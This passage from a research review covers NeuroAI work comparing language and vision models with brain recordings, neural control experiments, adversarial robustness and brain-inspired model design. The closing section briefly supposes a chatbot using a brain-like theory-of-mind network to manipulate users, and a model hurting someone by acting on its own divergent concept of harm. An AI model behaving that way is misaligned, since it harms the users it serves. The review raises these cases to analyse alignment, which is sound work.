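- The model's features must predict held-out brain activity better than controls such as random features, the same features shifted in time, or features from text with its word order shuffled.
- The model's profile across recording sites must resemble a brain's profile more than the controls do.
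- Removing one kind of information, for instance how unexpected each word is, must damage the prediction of the matching neural signal more than that of others.
- The evidence must be strong relative to how reliably brain recordings agree with each other.

Jia tested six models on electrode recordings from inside the skull and magnetic recordings from outside it. None of the 146 final comparisons met any of the four requirements. Looser rules would have produced many apparent successes. For example, 196 of 414 prediction results beat a simple baseline, but none of them beat the strongest control.

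This result is weaker evidence against language models than it looks, because the analysis found few relationships to test. Only 35 of the 414 results had a positive raw correlation with the brain data, whereas Feghhi and colleagues described earlier results in the field as "uniformly positive". Jia checked that the method could detect a signal. An artificial signal planted in the data passed all four tests, and in one dataset a brain profile from one recording session matched the profile from another. In a second dataset, however, one person's brain did not reliably pass as a model of another's, so a language model's failure there means little. A third dataset supplied 134 of the 146 comparisons.

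The largest of the six models tested had about 1.7 billion parameters, and GPT2-xl was not among them. Jia limits the conclusion to these models and the data used, and acknowledges that strict controls can remove some real language-related signal. The study is more useful for identifying the tests a claim of shared mechanism would have to pass than for judging language models.

### Sentences that drive the language network

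Researchers can also use a model to change brain activity. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, including Schrimpf, did this in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner, and the team fitted a regression to predict the language network's average response from GPT2-xl's activity. They then used it to predict responses to about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts, and selected the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest.

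Three new participants read the selected sentences mixed in with the original ones. The "drive" sentences produced responses about 86% higher than the originals did, and the "suppress" sentences about 98% lower. The sample was small, but the effects were large and the model had not used any data from the new participants. The confounds in Pereira2018 cannot explain these effects, since every sentence had six words and stood alone.

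The team then examined what the selected sentences had in common and found that the response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. Plain, predictable sentences suppressed activity in the language network, while odd sentences that readers could still partly understand produced the strongest response. The model helped establish this finding about the language network, but another model that tracked surprise and grammatical form could have selected similar sentences through different internal computations. The success therefore does not show that the brain computes these properties as GPT2-xl does.

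### Images that control neurons

The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reported in October that leading vision models predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons equally well, but some were better than others for synthesising images to control those neurons. Each series of images was meant to take a neuron through 11 firing rates, some far outside its normal range.

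In an earlier experiment, the same group compared two versions of ResNet-50, a common vision network (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*). One was standard, and the other had undergone adversarial training, which means it was trained on images with small alterations designed to fool it. The team recorded from face-selective areas of IT in two monkeys and fitted both networks to the responses to 800 photographs. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

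For the five most reliable recording sites, the researchers altered ten photographs in 11 steps each, using each network's predictions of what the site responds to. They showed the altered images to the monkey the next day. In the first monkey, firing correlated with the intended steps at an average of 0.86 for the adversarially trained network and 0.47 for the standard one. In the second monkey, the averages were 0.71 and 0.31. The team also made images for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

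Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reported the same pattern with five macaques and ten networks. Images from adversarially trained networks changed shapes, whereas those from the other networks mostly changed textures. The dispute with Bowers and colleagues involved a similar contrast, between a zebra's outline and its stripes.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation for why a model can predict a neuron's responses well but control them poorly. A linear model predicts the response as **w**·**x**, the sum of the image's features **x**, each multiplied by its fitted weight in **w**. To control the neuron, researchers change the image in the direction of **w**. Natural images vary a lot in their coarse features but very little in some of their fine ones. A wrong weight on a feature that hardly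 varies barely reduces prediction accuracy, but it can change the synthesised image in the wrong direction.

In an invented example, a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, with a true weight of 1. A regression fits that weight correctly but gives a fine feature a weight of 3 instead of 0. If the two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 across natural images, the predictions still correlate with the true responses at more than 0.999. But changing an image along the fitted weights moves the fine feature three units for every unit of the coarse one. For each such step, the regression predicts that the response will rise by 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, but it rises by only 1.

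The theory also makes models harder to rank. Wang and colleagues note that some networks whose own images fail to drive neurons can still predict which of another network's images will succeed. Such a network may contain suitable features that the regression has weighted badly. In the theory, these errors depend on the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the recordings. Failure to drive neurons is therefore evidence against the network and regression in combination, but does not rule out the network itself.

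Successful control is better evidence of a shared mechanism than prediction on ordinary photographs, because it tests the model on images made to depend on the features it uses. Such a test can also expose a confound that nobody anticipated. But it still only compares inputs with responses, so models that work differently can both pass. In Wang's experiment, adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers both controlled neurons well, although ResNets build up an image through local filters and vision transformers let distant parts of the image interact through attention. At most one of these mechanisms can match how the visual cortex works, and possibly neither does.

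To test a model's internal parts, researchers have to disturb the corresponding parts of the brain. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), from Schrimpf's laboratory, began to do this using a network whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. The team used the network to choose where to apply small electric currents in the high-level visual cortex of two macaques, and the stimulation changed the monkeys' choices in a recognition task. The model had to predict correctly where activity affects behaviour, as well as which images produce that activity. But a current excites many cells at once, so networks with different wiring could predict the same change in behaviour.

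## Whether neuroscience can make AI more robust and human-like

Schrimpf's claim about what neuroscience can do for AI has changed. In 2020, he and his colleagues expected models closer to primate brains and human behaviour to generalise more like people, resist adversarial attacks better and possibly use less energy. In his September 2025 talk, he instead stressed using neuroscience's methods to analyse networks. The 2020 prediction holds only if the brain's design is worth copying, but the 2025 claim could be true even if brains and AI models work quite differently, as long as the same tools work on both.

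### Copying the visual cortex

In 2020 Joel Dapello, Schrimpf and others tried to protect networks from adversarial attacks, which fool them with changes too small for people to notice. Their design, VOneNet, gives a network a first stage that imitates V1. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes this stage as having 512 channels of filters that detect stripes of particular widths and orientations. The designers drew the widths and orientations at random from the ranges neuroscientists had measured in real neurons. Half the channels imitate simple cells, which respond to a stripe in an exact position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. Random noise makes the output vary each time the same image is shown, as a neuron's does. Training adjusts the rest of the network but leaves this stage fixed.

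The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) called the improvement in adversarial robustness remarkable. Without the filters for the finest stripes, the network was less robust to adversarial attacks but more robust to blur. Gains against everyday image corruption, such as noise, were small.

The adversarial gains may also have been smaller than they looked. Many attacks calculate how each pixel should change to increase the network's error. An unusual first stage can make that calculation unreliable, so the attack fails even when some altered image would fool the network. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, could not run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on any of their seven VOneNets. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated the networks' robustness, although being unable to run an attack does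 not show that it would have succeeded.

Dapello, Schrimpf and others later trained a network to classify objects while also matching recordings from macaque IT. According to MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain*, training on brain data made the network more robust. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* adds that the network's errors became more like people's, even on kinds of objects it had not seen before. This is the most direct evidence for the 2020 prediction, because the researchers changed a network's similarity to the brain and then measured its robustness. But the method needs monkey brain recordings, which are far scarcer than labelled photographs.

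Among existing vision models, similarity to the brain is only weakly linked to robustness. Hoak and colleagues compared 118 models' scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks with their accuracy under attack. Average neural alignment explained at most 13% of the variance in robustness. Average behavioural alignment was significantly linked to robustness only under the weakest attack, where it explained 7.1%, and many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under stronger attacks. A few individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those that test how V1 and V2 respond to textures or whether a model recognises objects by shape. Specific kinds of resemblance may therefore matter for robustness, and an average score would hide them. The models also differed in design and training, so the correlations do not establish why some were robust.

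### Robust models that still see differently

Engineers can make a network robust without neuroscience by using adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation but no brain data. Networks trained this way were better than others at controlling neurons in monkeys. It is less clear whether the training makes a network more brain-like overall. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found that a short period of adversarial training improved alignment. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to macaque V4 and IT than ordinary networks were, though they had become much less similar to the ordinary networks. The two studies used different measures, and the second considered only information relevant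 to the classification task.

The brain's neurons may also be less robust than the 2020 prediction assumed. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) reported that neurons in monkeys' visual systems are about as susceptible to small, carefully chosen alterations to images as adversarially trained networks are. If so, matching those neurons more closely would not by itself make a network more robust than adversarial training already does.

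People still categorise images differently from these networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four adversarially trained classifiers disagree. For example, one might confidently label a picture a lion and the other a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. On the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. A participant's choice matched the majority view of the other participants at least 85% of the time.

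The one-half figure is partly due to the design. The two networks always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person, and the four networks' scores must average about 50%. But no network stood out, which is informative because one that categorised as people do would have scored about 85%. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

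### Brain alignment as models grow

Engineers would have less reason to copy the brain if better AI became more brain-like anyway. Schrimpf's early results pointed that way, at least for vision networks below 70% accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf tested the idea by training more than 600 vision models from scratch, varying their design, their size and the number of training images. They then fitted curves to the scores:

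behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*⁻⁰·¹⁶

Here *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. As *C* grows, the subtracted terms shrink towards zero, so behavioural alignment approaches a perfect 1 but neural alignment levels off at 0.48. Because the exponent is only 0.06, halving the remaining gap in behavioural alignment takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

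Training without labels produced the same plateau. Adding images improved alignment more than adding parameters (the adjustable weights in a network), and scale improved alignment with IT more than with V1. Brain-like design mattered mainly when there were few training images. CORnet-S, which Schrimpf's group had modelled on the visual stream, aligned relatively well at that stage, but other designs caught up with more images. Learning from less data is useful, but it falls short of the hope expressed in the 2018 Brain-Score paper that neuroscience would provide a higher ceiling. It also doesn't show that a brain-like network would use less energy once trained.

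*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) had gone further, arguing that networks were becoming worse models of IT as they got better at their tasks. But the benchmarks could explain part of the plateau. All the models were tested on the same few sets of monkey recordings, so a limitation in those data or in the regression would limit every model's score. Using human brain scans, Höfling and colleagues found that the best vision models could predict a person's brain activity about as well as another person's brain activity could. In his talk, Schrimpf said that scaling models as AI companies do would not solve brain modelling, but he called scaling up the brain data promising.

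Brain alignment also plateaus in language models. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) measured the alignment of eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 checkpoints as each trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the same number of units from each model to avoid favouring the larger ones. Alignment hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion and levelled off or declined. From 1 billion parameters upwards, larger models aligned less well on average.

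Brain alignment rose along with "formal" competence, or knowledge of linguistic rules, such as those that make a sentence grammatical. "Functional" competence, which includes reasoning and knowledge of the world, kept improving long after brain alignment had stopped rising. The team, which included Schrimpf, concluded that the language network mainly encodes linguistic form. This fits evidence from people with brain damage, who can lose language but keep their ability to reason. But any ability a model learns early and then stops improving at would track brain alignment in the same way, so the timing does not prove that grammar is the cause.

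The study also qualifies the 2021 claim about prediction. Brain alignment improved along with next-word prediction only for about the first 2 billion tokens of training. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting words, beyond human level, without becoming more brain-like. Six months later, Schrimpf's slides still included the older claim: "The better models can predict the next word, the more brain-like they are".

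Guobin Shen and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), which compared more than 600 language and vision models with human brain scans. Better-performing models tended to have higher brain alignment, and the link was much stronger for language models than for vision models. During training, alignment also rose before performance did. These findings are compatible with a plateau. If alignment rises and then flattens, a comparison that includes many weak models will still find a positive correlation. The Pythia models also showed early alignment, but the fact that alignment rises first does not mean that later abilities depend on it.

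The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins give a theoretical reason to expect convergence, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can solve it, so two systems that both solve a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. For example, a single light sensor can tell a black card from a white one, but very few designs can recognise any object from any angle in a cluttered room.

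The argument works only if the two systems face the same task under similar constraints. A language model learns to predict text and has far more of it to learn from than any child, while a person has to follow speech as it arrives and work out what the speaker wants. Training a model harder on its own task could therefore make it less like the brain, which would explain the plateaus. But a defender could blame any failure to converge on a difference in tasks. To test the principle, researchers would have to specify the brain's task in advance and check whether models trained on harder versions of it became more similar to the brain.

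### Finding the language units in a model

Schrimpf's 2025 claim about methods does not depend on convergence. One of his examples is the localizer, a short test such as the one that uses sentences and nonwords to find a person's language network. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute, Antoine Bosselut and Schrimpf applied that test to 18 language models, selecting the units in each model whose activity differed most between sentences and nonwords.

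They then switched those units off, which researchers can't do as precisely in a person. Disabling the selected units, about 1% of a model's total, severely damaged its performance on language tests, while disabling the same number of random units did not. The selected units also matched activity in the human language network better than random units did. The switching-off experiment is good evidence that a simple contrast from neuroscience can find units that a model needs for language. It does not show that those units perform the same function as neurons in the language network.

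The method is less reliable for other abilities. Localizers for demanding reasoning and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend, identified specialised units in only some models. In a follow-up, Jamaa, AlKhamissi, Ghosh and Schrimpf (2025) found that disabling the least responsive units sometimes did more damage than disabling the most responsive ones. A localizer can suggest which units matter, but researchers still need to disable those units to check.

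### A language model with brain-like modules

Schrimpf's group has also tried building the brain's division of labour into a model. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) describe MiCRo, which they built by copying each layer of an existing language model four times. The copies serve as "experts" patterned on the brain networks for language, difficult reasoning, social understanding and broader world knowledge. At every layer, a small program called a router sends each token to one of the experts.

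The team first trained the experts on 3,055 examples in which another AI model, GPT-4o, had labelled each phrase with the expert that should handle it. They then trained only the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 examples without such labels, and the experts largely kept their specialities.

Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on mathematics tests, whereas removing the social expert slightly raised them. The router's preference for the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence concerned mental states. The model relied on the language expert in its early layers and on the others later, which resembles the order in which the brain's networks take part, although nobody had specified this order. Other results matched the brain less closely. The theory-of-mind localizer did not reliably find the social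 expert, perhaps because it used only ten pairs of texts. Removing the language expert lowered performance on every test, including mathematics, although people with damaged language areas can often still reason and calculate. This difference may arise partly because MiCRo receives every problem as text.

The team compared MiCRo with two models trained on the same data, one with four unspecialised experts and one with no separate experts. On CogBench, a set of ten measures from seven psychology experiments, the MiCRo version with a one-billion-parameter base behaved more like people than either of them. It also did significantly better at reasoning, but the three-billion-parameter version, the largest the team tried, improved on only some of the reasoning tests. EPFL's announcement that MiCRo "thinks like we do" goes well beyond these results.

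AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test four experts that divided the work in another sensible way, such as by school subject, so the results support specialisation in general rather than the brain's version of it. They suggest that the method could work for technical fields or different languages. Designers may not need to impose modules, since *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a modular organisation emerges in language models.

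### Similar representations and shared values

Researchers who study representational alignment hope that machines that represent the world as people do will be easier to teach and understand, and will handle unfamiliar situations better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths provided some support for the last hope in 2023, when they found that vision models with more human-like representations were more robust to images that differed from their training data.

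*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, makes a broader case for borrowing from the brain. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and they can usually handle new situations, explore without disaster, understand what others mean and cooperate. If these abilities come from the brain's architecture and ways of learning, AI developers might be able to copy them. The paper proposes, among other things, training AI on brain data, imitating the brain's sensory systems and using neuroscience methods to interpret models. Schrimpf's work offers early support for all three, with the network trained on IT recordings for the first, VOneNet for the second and the language localizer for the third. None of those experiments tested whether a system cooperates or has good intentions.

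Schrimpf's claims in the 2020 article and the 2025 talk are about generalisation, robustness, energy use and the analysis of networks, not about values. A system's representations affect what it can tell apart, but its goals affect what it does with that information. A fraudster and a social worker may understand a lonely pensioner equally well, and their brains are much more alike than any brain and any AI model, but only the social worker wants to help. An accurate copy of the brain's theory-of-mind network could help a chatbot to comfort a user or to manipulate one. Human brains produce cruelty as well as kindness, so copying more of the brain would not automatically give a model the better motives. Matching human behaviour doesn't solve this either, since a model that takes risks as people do on CogBench is more human-like but not necessarily safer.

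Similar representations could still make value alignment easier. A developer who tells a model to avoid harm needs it to apply the word to roughly the same cases as people do. If its concept of harm differs from theirs in unusual cases, as the robust classifiers' concept of a lion did, the model could follow the instruction according to its own concept and hurt someone. A shared concept would remove that source of error and might also help people check what the model is doing. But a model can represent harm exactly as people do without being disposed to avoid it.
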